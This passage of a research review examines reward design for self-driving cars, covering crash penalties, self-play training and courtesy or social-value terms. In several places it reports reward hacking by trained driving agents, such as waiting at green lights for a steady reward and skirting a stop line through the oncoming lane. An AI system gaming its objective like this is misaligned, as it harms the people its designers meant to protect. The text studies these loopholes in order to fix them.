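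The ratio between the collision and time penalties matters most when the car must decide whether to pull out in front of someone. Isele and colleagues' 2018 reward function for crossing intersections, which ranks staying parked above crashing, subtracts 0.05 per second and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the far side. Going one second sooner gains 0.05, while a crash loses about 11, including the missed reward for arriving. Going sooner therefore raises the expected reward whenever it adds less than a 1-in-220 chance of a crash. A driver who took a 1-in-220 risk twice a day would crash about three times a year.

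### The car that learns not to move

A practical reason to keep crash penalties low is that an agent crashes constantly early in training. If the penalty is severe, the agent may learn that staying still is the best policy and never gather the experience it needs to improve.

*DriveMind* (2025) describes earlier methods whose only reward was a penalty for collisions. With one of them, the car settled at almost zero speed, an extreme case because it had nothing to gain by moving. A less extreme reward in the same comparison favoured smooth driving and included large safety penalties. The car trained with it did drive, but often too cautiously.

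Knox and colleagues raise this objection themselves and give two answers. Training could start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or with a small crash penalty that is raised to its true value as the car improves. Because the small penalty is temporary, the final reward still reflects how much risk people accept. They leave it to later work to show that a car could learn this way.

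In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) cite the audit and replace the usual sum of shaped rewards with one main reward, the percentage of the route completed. Infractions such as speeding reduce this reward while they last, and a collision ends the drive and subtracts 1 point out of a possible 100. They kept that penalty small so that a planner early in training would not lose points for starting to drive. The resulting planner drove much better in CARLA than earlier reinforcement-learning planners. But a drive that crashes halfway still scores +49, while staying parked scores 0, so the reward fails the same preference check as the older ones.

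Besides the crash penalty, this reward function has another protection for other people. If a one-second forecast at constant speed predicts a collision, the function halves the car's reward for the next 500 simulation steps, or 50 seconds of driving. This could heavily penalise a very tight merge, but it would not penalise one that leaves more than a second and still makes the driver behind brake hard.

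The same team also trained cars in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, in scenes lasting 15 seconds. A car that finished its route early could earn no more reward, so it lost nothing by crashing. Jaeger and colleagues found that planners "would behave aggressively" to make short-term progress and put less emphasis on avoiding collisions. They give no measurements of this behaviour, but they attribute it to the reward. To fix it, they awarded 60 of the 100 points for getting through the scene without a collision or other event that ends it. Under the new reward, a parked car correctly scores higher than one that crashes halfway, with 60 points against just under 50. Break-even is still only about three-quarters of a trip per collision.

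### Loopholes and missing terms

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend. Knox and colleagues suggest looking for it by taking a drive that contains undesirable behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and scoring both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward function probably has a loophole.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reports no catastrophic loopholes in the published driving rewards it examined, and suggests that trial and error had probably already removed them. For eight of the papers, researchers described their design process, and all had adjusted the reward until the car drove acceptably. Trial and error catches faults that a designer notices, such as a car driving in circles to collect points. It is less likely to catch a merge that looks smooth from inside the car but makes the simulated driver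 behind it brake.

Jaeger and colleagues later found a loophole in the reward for Roach, a popular CARLA planner. The car received a reward for travelling at the right speed, which is zero at a red light. Some cars learned to wait at green lights until they turned red, because standing at a red light gave them a steady reward with no risk of a crash. Many stopped doing this with further training but still slowed down as they approached a green light, which would hold up everyone behind them on a real road.

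Using a test score as a reward can also create loopholes. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a score that checks a planned path only at three and five seconds, so the car can drift between those points without penalty. The paper's method checks the path every second during training.

The check for missing attributes is the most relevant to selfish cost functions. Knox and colleagues list all ten reward functions in full, and none has a term for making another driver brake or delaying them. The nearest equivalents are a reward for keeping away from the closest vehicle, penalties for driving on the pavement or in the opposite lane, and, in one paper, a penalty twice as large for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian as for hitting a tree.

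One suggested remedy is to measure every outcome in money and add up the gains and losses of everyone affected. Some of the prices already exist. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. A second of delay to the driver behind could then count in the same units as a second of delay to the passenger.

### Practice since the audit

Later reviews describe much the same practices. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts reward terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Most of the papers it covers add the terms together, with no way to prioritise safety. The simplest safety term gives the same penalty for a low-speed bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed, and no penalty for a near miss. The comfort terms mostly concern the car's own acceleration, jerk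 and steering. Several of the papers were also in the earlier audit, so the two sets of findings are only partly independent.

The largest of these reviews, *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), covers about 100 papers that used CARLA. The most common reward terms concerned collisions, speed and distance from the lane centre. Some papers also penalised a short time to collision or coming too close to a pedestrian. None of the listed terms measures braking or delay imposed on another driver, but the review excludes research that trains several vehicles together, where such terms might be more likely to appear.

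Neither review repeated the crash calculations, so there is no newer figure to compare with the seven out of nine. The earlier practices persist in individual papers. For example, the reward function in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises distance from the lane centre and adds reward for both distance travelled and speed, which largely measure the same thing.

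*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes effects on surrounding traffic among the possible criteria for judging driving, but warns that too many terms make a reward harder to tune and can send conflicting signals. It advises designers to define success at the task first and keep only the terms they need. If they define success as arriving without a crash, following this advice could lead them to omit a penalty for making other drivers brake.

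Some researchers now automate the trial and error of designing reward functions. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), AI agents write the reward function's code to maximise the trained car's success rate at its task. A term for other drivers' braking would serve that aim only if it raised the success rate.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the preference check into a measure of how closely a reward function's ranking matches a human stakeholder's. The result depends on which stakeholder the designer asks, since a passenger in a self-driving car and a driver it cuts in front of might rank the same two merges differently.

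In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) report that even experts commonly design rewards by trial and error. They propose that designers start with the goals of a task and keep asking why each one matters until they reach the fundamental ones. Designers then choose measurable outcomes and set the weights by asking people to choose between pairs of invented drives, with each answer ruling out roughly half of the remaining possibilities. As with inverse reinforcement learning, the answers can only set weights for outcomes the designers have already chosen. In the paper's driving example, the fundamental goals are to minimise time, cost, collisions and passenger discomfort.

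## Simulation experiments with drivers trained by self-play

An audit shows which drives a reward function ranks highest, but not whether a trained car would learn to drive that way. Self-play tests this more directly. A neural network practises for simulated decades in traffic made up of copies of itself. In the purest version, the written reward is the only measure of good driving, and the network sees no recordings of human drivers. It can learn habits such as how closely to follow, who goes first at a junction and how long to wait only from the reward, the road layout or the other copies.

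### How self-play works

The simulator puts cars on a map and gives each one a destination. At every step, each car passes what it can observe to the same network, which returns an action such as braking or steering left. The simulator then moves all the cars and calculates a separate reward for each. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward than expected more likely, and the updated network drives every car in the next round. *TerraZero* (2026), which describes a newer simulator of this kind, calls this an automatic curriculum, because the traffic becomes more competent as the network does.

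Self-play with a selfish reward still produces selfish driving, even though the same network drives both the car that cuts in and the car that has to brake. Training normally credits an action only with the later rewards of the car that took it. If a merge saves one car a second and delays the car behind by two seconds, training still makes merging more likely. Separately, the network learns to brake and make room when it drives the car behind, because a crash would lower that car's reward more than the delay.

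Self-play is best known from games such as chess and Go, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most of self-play's successes come from games of roughly this kind, whereas in driving both sides can gain or lose together. This matters because an optimal chess strategy is safe against any opponent, while a driving convention works only if the other driver shares it. Two copies of a simulated driver might learn that the faster car goes first over a narrow bridge. This would work whenever they met each other, but fail with a person who expected the car on the priority side to go first.

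### Gigaflow

The largest published experiment comes from researchers at Apple. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used a simulator called Gigaflow to run 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The network never saw human driving. These were the main terms in its reward:

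| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 |
| Collision | −(0 to 3), and −0.1 for each m/s of speed |
| Leaving the road | −(0 to 3) |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −(0 to 1) |
| Exceeding a comfort limit, per step | −(0 to 0.1) |

Smaller terms covered lane position, direction, forward motion, reversing and the passage of time. None counted braking or delay that a car caused to someone else.

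Each car drew its own weights at random from the ranges in the table at the start of each episode. The network received these weights as input, so it learned to drive under any combination of them. For a crash at 10 metres per second, a car with a collision weight of 0 lost 1 point, which it could earn back at the next waypoint, while a car with a weight of 3 lost 4 points. Some cars drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. No car could see another's weights, so each had to drive without knowing how cautious or reckless its neighbours were. After training, an operator could select a cautious or reckless driver by changing the input weights, without retraining the network.

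The cautious driver beat the best previous scores on three benchmarks, including two built from recorded traffic. In one of these it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, of which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five to be both avoidable and its own fault. It also covered 7% more distance than the human drivers had in the same scenes. In a separate test among copies of itself, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the comparison is weak evidence of safety among people, because every car in that test ran the same network with the highest collision weight and perceived vehicles as slightly larger than they were.

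These results are evidence against a simple version of the argument about selfish rewards, because a driver trained for thousands of simulated years on a reward with no term for other people's convenience rarely crashed. They are less informative about aggressive driving that does not end in a crash, because none of the headline results measures how hard other vehicles had to brake.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had to work around one source of impatience. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, and Gigaflow discounted them by 0.1% per step of 0.3 seconds. If rewards worth 4 points lie just beyond a red light, waiting ten seconds reduces their value by about 0.13 points, and waiting a minute reduces it by about 0.73. A car that loses 0.5 points for crossing the line would therefore score higher by waiting at the short light and running the long one. The team kept red lights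 to ten seconds or less during training so that cars with a high red-light penalty would never gain by running one. The trained network also waited at much longer lights in the benchmarks. The shorter lights kept the network from encountering the incentive to run long ones during training, but the discount remained in the objective and also applies to waiting for a gap in traffic.

### When the aggressive setting scores better

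Random weights also allow a driver's style to change while its skill stays the same. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, trained one network with the method that Distelzweig and colleagues used for their aggressive, normal and cautious drivers, and tested it on their benchmark. A drive scores zero if it misses its goal or ends in an at-fault collision; otherwise, its score depends on the car's own comfort and lane-keeping. In the 1,000 most interactive scenes, switching from the normal to the aggressive setting raised the score from 58.5 to 69.9 out of 100 and the rate of at-fault collisions from 3.75% to 4.38%. A developer who tuned the weights to maximise the score would therefore choose the more aggressive car.

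The normal driver's most common failure, however, was excessive caution. It ran out of time in 23.1% of tests, often because it kept giving way or got stuck in a standoff. Since a scene lasts only about nine seconds, some of these delays may have been too short for anyone on a real road to mind. Still, they show that self-play on a selfish reward does not always produce a pushy car, because the outcome depends on the weights.

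Wei and colleagues then went back to a point before each failure and let the car try again in several styles, from cautious to aggressive. They trained the network to copy only attempts that succeeded without causing any other vehicle to crash or leave the road, or to do so sooner than it had before. The new network scored 66.6 at the normal setting, and its at-fault collisions fell to 2.6%. Much of the original hesitation was therefore unnecessary for safety. But an attempt that forced another car to brake hard could still pass the check, and Wei and colleagues leave measuring the finished driver's effect on surrounding vehicles to later work.

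### Giving way in Tartu

Some traffic rules are absent from the reward. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained Gigaflow-style drivers on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run a real car. They set no penalty for crossing stop or yield lines because their map did not distinguish between the two and they did not want the car to stop when nobody was coming. The network still received the lines' positions as input.

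Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenes to test whether the network had learned priority anyway. In each scene, one car was on the main road and another was approaching from a side road with a stop line, and they would collide if both held their speed. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, which is the reverse of what the rule requires. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the network, the outcome changed in only one scene.

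The cars had evidently settled who would go first in some other way, perhaps by speed or position, and the reward did not favour the legal order. A person on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait. If it pulled out, that person would have to brake and would probably call it aggressive, even though the same manoeuvre had worked between copies.

The policy also treated pedestrians unevenly. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in front of the crosswalk in 14% of scenes, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove in front of them in 15%. Sisask and colleagues count the first two as yielding, for a total of 85%. A reward that penalises contact but not discomfort should lead the car to pass behind pedestrians, since this avoids a collision and delays the car only slightly. Whether it frightens the pedestrian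 depends on the distance and speed, which the percentages do not capture.

The simulated pedestrians in Tartu followed fixed paths, so the network could not learn that people stop for cars. In *SHRED*, by contrast, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, each with its own kind of movement and reward. They doubled a car's collision penalty when the other party was a pedestrian. Their traffic resembled recorded traffic slightly more closely than Gigaflow's, scoring 0.631 against 0.619 on a standard measure of realism. A version with the same rewards and movement for everyone scored 0.604. Better hand-written rewards can evidently make self-play more lifelike without human data. However, pedestrians trained this way can learn to wait at the kerb, and cars can then learn to expect it.

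### Red lights and careless neighbours

The Tartu reward also had a loophole. It penalised a car for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction. Some cars learned to avoid the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations in the CARLA simulator and attributed about 16% to this manoeuvre. Most of the rest arose because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but is not fully inside the junction when the light changes.

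This is strictly reward hacking, and it exposes oncoming drivers to a risk that the red-light term was meant to prevent. Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red. They could not explain why Gigaflow had hardly any such violations with what they believed was a very similar reward. Failures to yield are harder to penalise because the researchers have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car gave way at a line.

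They also checked whether the random weights had the intended effect. Late in training, 49% of collisions involved a car whose collision weight was below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If cars meet at random, 19% of pairs include such a car, so those pairs crashed about four times as often as the others. The set-up may explain part of this difference, because a crash ended the drive only for cars with a weight of at least 0.5, while cars with lower weights could continue and crash again.

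The other car's weight made little difference. A careful driver could not make up for a careless one, and Sisask and colleagues suggest this is because both drivers must act to avoid a collision. The Tartu policy showed the same dependence on other drivers when it drove among vehicles that weren't running it. In CARLA, it sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another car was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but neither then moved out of the way, so the policy stayed stuck. Sisask and colleagues list excessive reliance on other vehicles' cooperation among the likely reasons their drivers did worse than Gigaflow's.

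### A bare reward and half an hour of human driving

Gigaflow and the Tartu drivers had rewards with many terms. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) based the reward on only three outcomes. A car gained 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They trained the driver for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in scenes whose road layouts, starting positions and goals came from recordings by Waymo vehicles.

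The resulting driver drove through narrow gaps and finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for a version trained with some human data. The reward function had no term for speed. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the hurry to discounting, which reduced the value of future rewards by 1% per tenth of a second, a much steeper rate than Gigaflow's. Arriving after four seconds was worth 0.67 points, and arriving after five was worth 0.61. If a crash would happen two seconds into the drive, saving that one second increases the expected reward unless it adds more than about a 4% risk of crashing.

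To test the driver among people, the team put it into 10,000 new scenes in which everyone else repeated their recorded movements. It had an at-fault collision in 2.1% of them. They then trained a second driver with the same reward and an extra penalty for departing from human behaviour. For this they first fitted a separate network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, made up of 200 clips of nine seconds each. This imitator stayed fixed while the new driver trained by self-play on a combined loss:

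$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid o)}\right]$$

Here *L*_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, *o* is what the car observes and *a* is a possible action. The imitator gives each action a probability *τ*, and the new driver gives it a probability *π*. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two drivers' probabilities are. Its weight, *λ*, is 0.075.

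Suppose the imitator has an 80% chance of waiting and a 20% chance of going. If the new driver has the same probabilities, the divergence is zero. If it waits half the time, the divergence is 0.19, and if it waits only 5% of the time, the divergence is 1.9. The driver can still depart from the imitator where the reward outweighs the penalty, but the penalty is large if it almost never does what people usually do. Training applies the penalty in the situations the driver gets into, including ones that don't appear in the human clips.

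With this penalty, at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to about 0.7%. The remaining crashes were also milder. The driver without human data changed speed by more than 15 miles per hour in 23.3% of its at-fault collisions, compared with 2.0% for a driver with the penalty. In videos, the regularised driver keeps longer following distances, cuts in less and yields more at junctions.

The team's overall score, the share of scenes in which the car reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road, was 0.967 without human data and 0.968 with 30 minutes of it. A developer who looked only at this score would have seen no reason to add the human data. The regularised driver left the road more often, and more of its collisions were not its fault.

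### Why so little data may be enough

On its own, the imitator completed only 37% of the scenes with replayed traffic, so the new driver must have learned to drive through self-play, not from the imitator's half hour of data. That data could still influence how it drove, probably because many different policies reach the goal without crashing and earn nearly the same reward. A small amount of human data can then steer training towards those that move at a human pace and leave human gaps, while the reward corrects the imitator's mistakes.

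Cornelisse and colleagues say they do not fully understand how this correction works. Some of the gain may come from driving more slowly, which a speed penalty or a gentler discount might also achieve. The figure of 30 minutes does not include the contribution of the recorded scenes. With the same human data but only ten training scenes instead of 50,000, the at-fault rate was 14%.

Wei and colleagues got weaker results when they adapted the penalty to their own network. They added it during a short extra stage at the end of training, and the average score rose by 3.1 points in randomly chosen scenes but by only 0.2 in the most interactive ones. Their driver had already completed its main training with a richer reward, so the experiment did not replicate the original. The results suggest that human data may help less once a driver's behaviour is established.

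*TerraZero* also objects in principle to penalties of this kind, arguing that they tie a policy to recorded behaviour when self-play could explore beyond it. The gap between the 37% imitator and the driver it helped to train suggests that the tie can be loose. *SPACeR* (2025) warns instead that policies which only maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people, so it anchors self-play to a large model trained on human driving. Neither approach makes a car more considerate than the drivers it imitates.

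### Three failures that look alike

These experiments point to three causes that may lead a car trained by self-play to pull out and force another driver to brake. The other driver cannot tell which one applies, but the three causes need different fixes.

| Failure | What the car does | What would reveal it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | Correctly predicts that others will brake or wait, and gains time from it | Other people's braking and delay, even in drives without a crash | Count those costs or limit the manoeuvre |
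| Unfamiliar convention | Uses a rule for who goes first that people do not share | Smooth driving among copies and conflicts with people | Human data or explicit priority rules |
| Reliance on cooperation | Leaves no way out if the other driver does not make room | Crashes when others fail to react | Training among inattentive drivers |

The priority scenes in Tartu are the clearest case of an unfamiliar convention, and the standoffs in CARLA look like reliance on cooperation. The narrow gaps in Cornelisse and colleagues' experiment are harder to classify. The car may have entered them because its objective penalised delay so heavily, because it relied on other cars to brake as its copies had learned to do, or both.

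Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made up to 5% of Gigaflow's cars occasionally blind to other vehicles and up to 10% prone to sudden braking, so that the network would not need other people's cooperation to stay safe. This should make it less reliant on cooperation, but it adds no penalty for cutting in on drivers who reliably brake.

### What replayed drivers cannot show

Simulations that replay recorded drivers are worse at detecting aggression than any other failure. A replayed driver does not brake when a car cuts in, speed up to close a gap, hesitate, or wave someone through, so the simulation cannot measure how hard a real driver would have braked. The test penalises a car for relying on cooperation that real people might have given, but it does not measure the burden that cooperating would place on them.

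The usual definition of fault adds to the problem. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, a collision was the car's fault only if it was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. If the car cut in and the replayed driver behind ran into it, the collision did not count as the car's fault, even though a tight merge is what a selfish cost function is most likely to favour. The rule is reasonable in that replayed drivers also run into cars that are merely slower than the original vehicle. With 30 minutes of human data, collisions in which the car was not at fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3% of scenes, perhaps because the resulting driver was slower.

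Simulated traffic that does react gives a less clear result. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their drivers in 200 especially interactive scenes, both against replayed humans and against traffic controlled by the IDM. The at-fault collision rates, with margins of about half a percentage point or less, were:

| Human data in training | Replayed humans | IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
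| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Human data improved results against replayed drivers in every case, but three hours of it made almost no difference in IDM traffic. IDM cars always give way, so a driver that cuts in also scores better in IDM traffic than it should.

The simulated cars also had an easier task than real ones. The Tartu drivers knew the exact position and speed of nearby vehicles, and Gigaflow added only simple noise to what its cars observed. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues caution that they worked entirely in simulation and that nobody can claim the same performance on real roads until the policy has been transferred to them. Sisask and colleagues consider their drivers' collision rates still too high for the streets of Tartu.

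## Cost terms that count the interests of other road users

A selfish car cuts in because its cost function leaves out the other driver's braking, so the most direct fix is to add a term for it. Such a term can make the car more considerate than human drivers, which a penalty for departing from human driving cannot do. The designer must still decide whose costs to count, what to compare them with and how heavily to weigh them.

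### The courtesy term

Sun and colleagues give their courteous car this cost function:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{own}} + \lambda \max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{ref}}\}$$

*C*_own is the selfish cost. *C_H* is the other driver's cost if the car carries out its plan and the other driver responds in the way that is best for them. The reference cost, *C_H*^ref, is the lowest cost the other driver could have had in some other situation, such as a road without the car. The weight λ (lambda) is how much extra cost of its own the car will accept to reduce the other driver's cost by one unit. The planner already estimates *C_H*, and the courtesy term includes that estimate in the car's own score.

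In the merging example, suppose the driver is certain to brake, and their cost is 8 if the car cuts them off and 2 if it merges into the larger gap. Their cost is 0 if the car waits, and would also be 0 if the car were not there, so the reference cost is 0.

| | Cut in | Larger gap | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's own cost | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Other driver's cost | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total at λ = 0.1** | 2.8 | 3.2 | 5 |
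| **Total at λ = 0.5** | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total at λ = 2** | 18 | 7 | 5 |

The car cuts in when λ is below 1/6, because 2 + 8λ is then less than 3 + 2λ. It takes the larger gap when λ is between 1/6 and 1, and waits when λ is above 1. Taking the larger gap instead of cutting in raises the car's cost by 1 and lowers the driver's by 6, so even a small weight prevents the worst manoeuvre. Waiting raises the car's cost by another 2 and lowers the driver's by only another 2, so the car waits only if it weighs the driver's costs more heavily than its own.

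The courtesy term depends on which vehicle is in the next lane, whereas a heavier weight on the car's own risk does not. If that vehicle were a loaded lorry and each option's cost to it were three times as high, the totals for a car with a λ of 0.5 would be 14, 6 and 5, and the car would wait.

This depends on the planner estimating the driver's costs accurately. If it put them at a quarter of their true value, the totals for the ordinary driver would be 3, 3.25 and 5, and the same car would cut in.

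### Choosing the reference case

Sun and colleagues try three reference cases: the self-driving car is absent, it is there only to help the human driver, or it carries on as before, for instance at its current speed. When the car changes lanes or turns left across traffic, all three give the same reference cost, because the driver would have gone on undisturbed. The reference costs differ when the driver wants to turn right onto a road where the car is approaching from the left. The costs below are invented for that scene.

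| | Car goes first | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Car's own cost | 1 | 3 |
| Driver's cost | 4 | 0 |
| Courtesy term before weighting, if the reference is an absent or helpful car (0) | 4 | 0 |
| Courtesy term before weighting, if the reference is a car that carries on (4) | 0 | 0 |

If the reference is an absent or helpful car, the self-driving car yields once λ is above 1/2. If the reference is a car that carries on, the driver would have had to slow down anyway, so going first adds nothing to the driver's cost and the self-driving car goes first however large λ is. In simulation, the car also went first with that reference and slowed down with the other two.

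Yielding gets no credit in the last row because the formula counts any improvement on the reference as zero. Sun and colleagues deliberately left out a bonus for helping. They draw on prospect theory, a psychological theory of choice in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and conclude that a courteous car should focus on not making anyone worse off. With a bonus, the car would have yielded under the third reference too when λ was above 1/2.

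The reference case matters only because the cost term gives no bonus for leaving the other driver better off than in that case. Without that rule, the car would subtract the same fixed reference cost from every plan's score, which cannot change which plan it chooses. If the reference is a fully helpful car, no plan can leave the driver better off, so the car chooses exactly as if its cost function included the driver's whole cost. Using an absent car as the reference makes a difference only when the real car could leave the driver better off than if it weren't there, for instance by holding back a third vehicle.

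The carrying-on reference roughly fits the right of way in this scene, since traffic on a main road normally goes before vehicles turning onto it. But it uses the car's previous behaviour as the standard, even if that behaviour was unreasonable. If the car had been speeding towards the junction, the reference would be to keep speeding. The car also replans every tenth of a second and uses its last action as the new reference, so if it edged across gradually, it could in principle compare each step only with the one before.

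### What the courteous car did

In the simulated lane change, raising λ widened the gap the car left when it merged ahead of another driver. At the highest setting, that driver could hold their speed. In the left turn, the courteous car waited in the middle of the intersection until the oncoming driver had passed.

In one scene, the car has to use the oncoming lane to get past an obstacle while a person is driving towards the car. The selfish car pulled out and forced the person to brake, while the courteous car waited. Sun and colleagues then added a third vehicle, not driven by a person, behind the car. With a high enough λ, the car backed up to block this vehicle until the oncoming driver had safely passed, then went around the obstacle.

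The self-driving car's cost function gave a large weight to the oncoming driver's inconvenience and none to the third vehicle's, so obstructing the third vehicle added very little to the total cost. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be practical on real roads. If a person had been in the third vehicle, the car's courtesy to the oncoming driver would have made it aggressive towards that person.

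They also tested whether people drive as if they had a courtesy term. They took 153 left lane changes on Interstate 80 in California from NGSIM, a US government dataset of vehicle movements filmed from buildings. They used 100 to fit two cost functions by inverse reinforcement learning, one selfish and one with a courtesy term, and tested both on the other 53. The function with the courtesy term produced paths that were closer to the ones people had driven and left larger gaps for the driver behind than the selfish function's paths did.

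This is reasonable evidence that the selfish function was missing something, but it does not show that the missing factor was courtesy. Adding the courtesy term also changed the other fitted weights. Relative to the weight on reaching the target lane, the weight on speed fell from about 20,800 to 196 and the weight on jerk rose from 580 to 67,000. Some of the gentler merging could therefore come from the heavier penalty on jerk. Drivers may also leave room behind them to protect their own cars.

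The fit also doesn't determine what λ should be. Sun and colleagues say λ is difficult to set, and they doubt that human driving is the right standard to copy. They suggest designers might choose a higher value than people use, particularly when the car has no passengers. They studied courtesy towards only one person at a time, and expect that being courteous to everyone on a busy road would be hard.

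### Social value orientation

Psychologists use social value orientation (SVO) to describe how people divide rewards between themselves and someone else. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle φ (phi) and give each driver the utility

$$U = \cos\varphi \cdot r_{\text{own}} + \sin\varphi \cdot r_{\text{other}}$$

where the two *r* terms are the rewards to the driver and to the other party. With costs instead of rewards, the driver minimises cos φ · *C*_own + sin φ · *C_H*. For any angle between −90° and 90°, dividing by cos φ leaves the ranking of plans unchanged and gives *C*_own + tan φ · *C_H*. In the merging example, where the reference cost is 0, λ is therefore simply tan φ.

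| Orientation | φ | Equivalent λ | Choice in the merging example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | −1 | Cut in |
| Egoistic | 0° | 0 | Cut in |
| Prosocial | 45° | 1 | Larger gap and waiting tie |
| Altruistic | 90° | No finite value | Wait |

The car switches from cutting in to taking the larger gap at about 9.5°, so it can weight its own interests far more heavily than those of other road users and still avoid the worst option.

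The two approaches differ when a car can help another road user, because SVO has no reference case and so rewards making someone better off as much as not making them worse off. In the right-turn scene, a car with any angle above about 27° yields, while a courteous car whose reference case is carrying on never does. SVO also allows negative angles, at which a driver gains from another's loss. Sun and colleagues model the person as only reacting to the car, whereas Schwarting and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium.

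As it drives, the car also estimates other drivers' angles. It predicts what a driver would do at each of several angles and checks which prediction best matches what the driver does. In one recorded merge, the driver in the target lane first refused to make room and appeared egoistic. A few seconds later, the driver dropped back, which looked more prosocial, and then closed the gap once the other car had merged.

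Schwarting and colleagues tested these predictions on 92 motorway merges from NGSIM. Their baseline treated other vehicles as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Modelling the drivers as egoistic players in a game reduced the squared position error by 5%. Giving each driver the fixed angle that best suited the merge reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle throughout the merge reduced it by 25%. Merging drivers also tended to be more competitive than the others.

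The 25% is a gain in prediction, and a selfish planner could also use it to identify drivers who will make room. In a simulated left turn, the car waited for two egoistic drivers and then turned in front of an altruistic one who slowed down. The car's own angle determines how it would act if that driver minded slowing down, and Schwarting and colleagues leave the choice of angle to the designer or user. They say a prosocial setting may be desirable, but also suggest that a car could become more competitive while merging, as people do.

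Some planners described as social have cost functions that leave out other people's interests. The full title of *MPCFormer* (2025) describes the driving as "socially-aware", but the planner's cost function has terms only for the car's own position, speed, comfort, target lane, heading and steering.

### Can one angle describe a driver?

Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object in *SocialDriveGen* that a single angle cannot distinguish a selfish driver, who cares about their own safety but not other people's, from a reckless one, who cares little about either. Changing the angle to put less weight on the driver's own interests puts more on the other person's, so it cannot lower the weight on both people's safety at once.

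In the merging example, if the driver in the next lane will not brake, the car's costs are 21, 8.5 and 5, and a selfish car waits. A reckless car that gave risk a tenth of its normal weight would have costs of 3, 3.1 and 5, and would cut in. A model with only one adjustable angle could explain that choice only by making the angle negative, as though the car counted harm to the other driver as a benefit.

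Tian and colleagues also object that SVO counts all of another driver's rewards, including goals that nobody outside that driver's car can see. They apply the angle only to safety, comfort and ordinary good driving, and add the driver's own goal separately:

$$R = k\,(\cos\varphi \cdot I_{\text{own}} + \sin\varphi \cdot I_{\text{other}}) + G_{\text{own}}$$

*I* stands for the rewards that others can infer, *G* for the goal, such as completing a lane change, and *k* for how much the driver cares about anything besides the goal. Tian and colleagues use this reward to generate varied traffic for testing self-driving cars. These are some of their results, where a close encounter means a time to collision below four seconds:

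| Simulated driver | *k* | φ | Scenes with a close encounter | Goal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 1 | 0° | 67.3% | 0.37 |
| Prosocial | 1 | 45° | 63.6% | 0.48 |
| Competitive | 1 | −45° | 72.7% | 0.31 |
| Egoistic, focused on the goal | 0.3 | 0° | 69.1% | 0.69 |

Lowering *k* nearly doubled the goal reward but only slightly changed the share of close encounters, whereas changing the angle had a larger effect on close encounters. The two settings evidently have different effects, which supports the first objection. The second objection also applies to the courtesy term, because a planner can infer that hard braking is unpleasant, but not that it will make someone miss their exit.

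### Altruistic rewards in training

Designers can also include other people's interests in the reward used to train a neural network. If the reward counts the other car's delay at a social value orientation (SVO) angle above about 27°, training discourages rather than encourages a merge that saves the self-driving car one second but delays the other car by two.

Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, trained groups of automated cars in this way. Their reward uses a second angle, θ (theta), to split the concern for others between automated cars and people:

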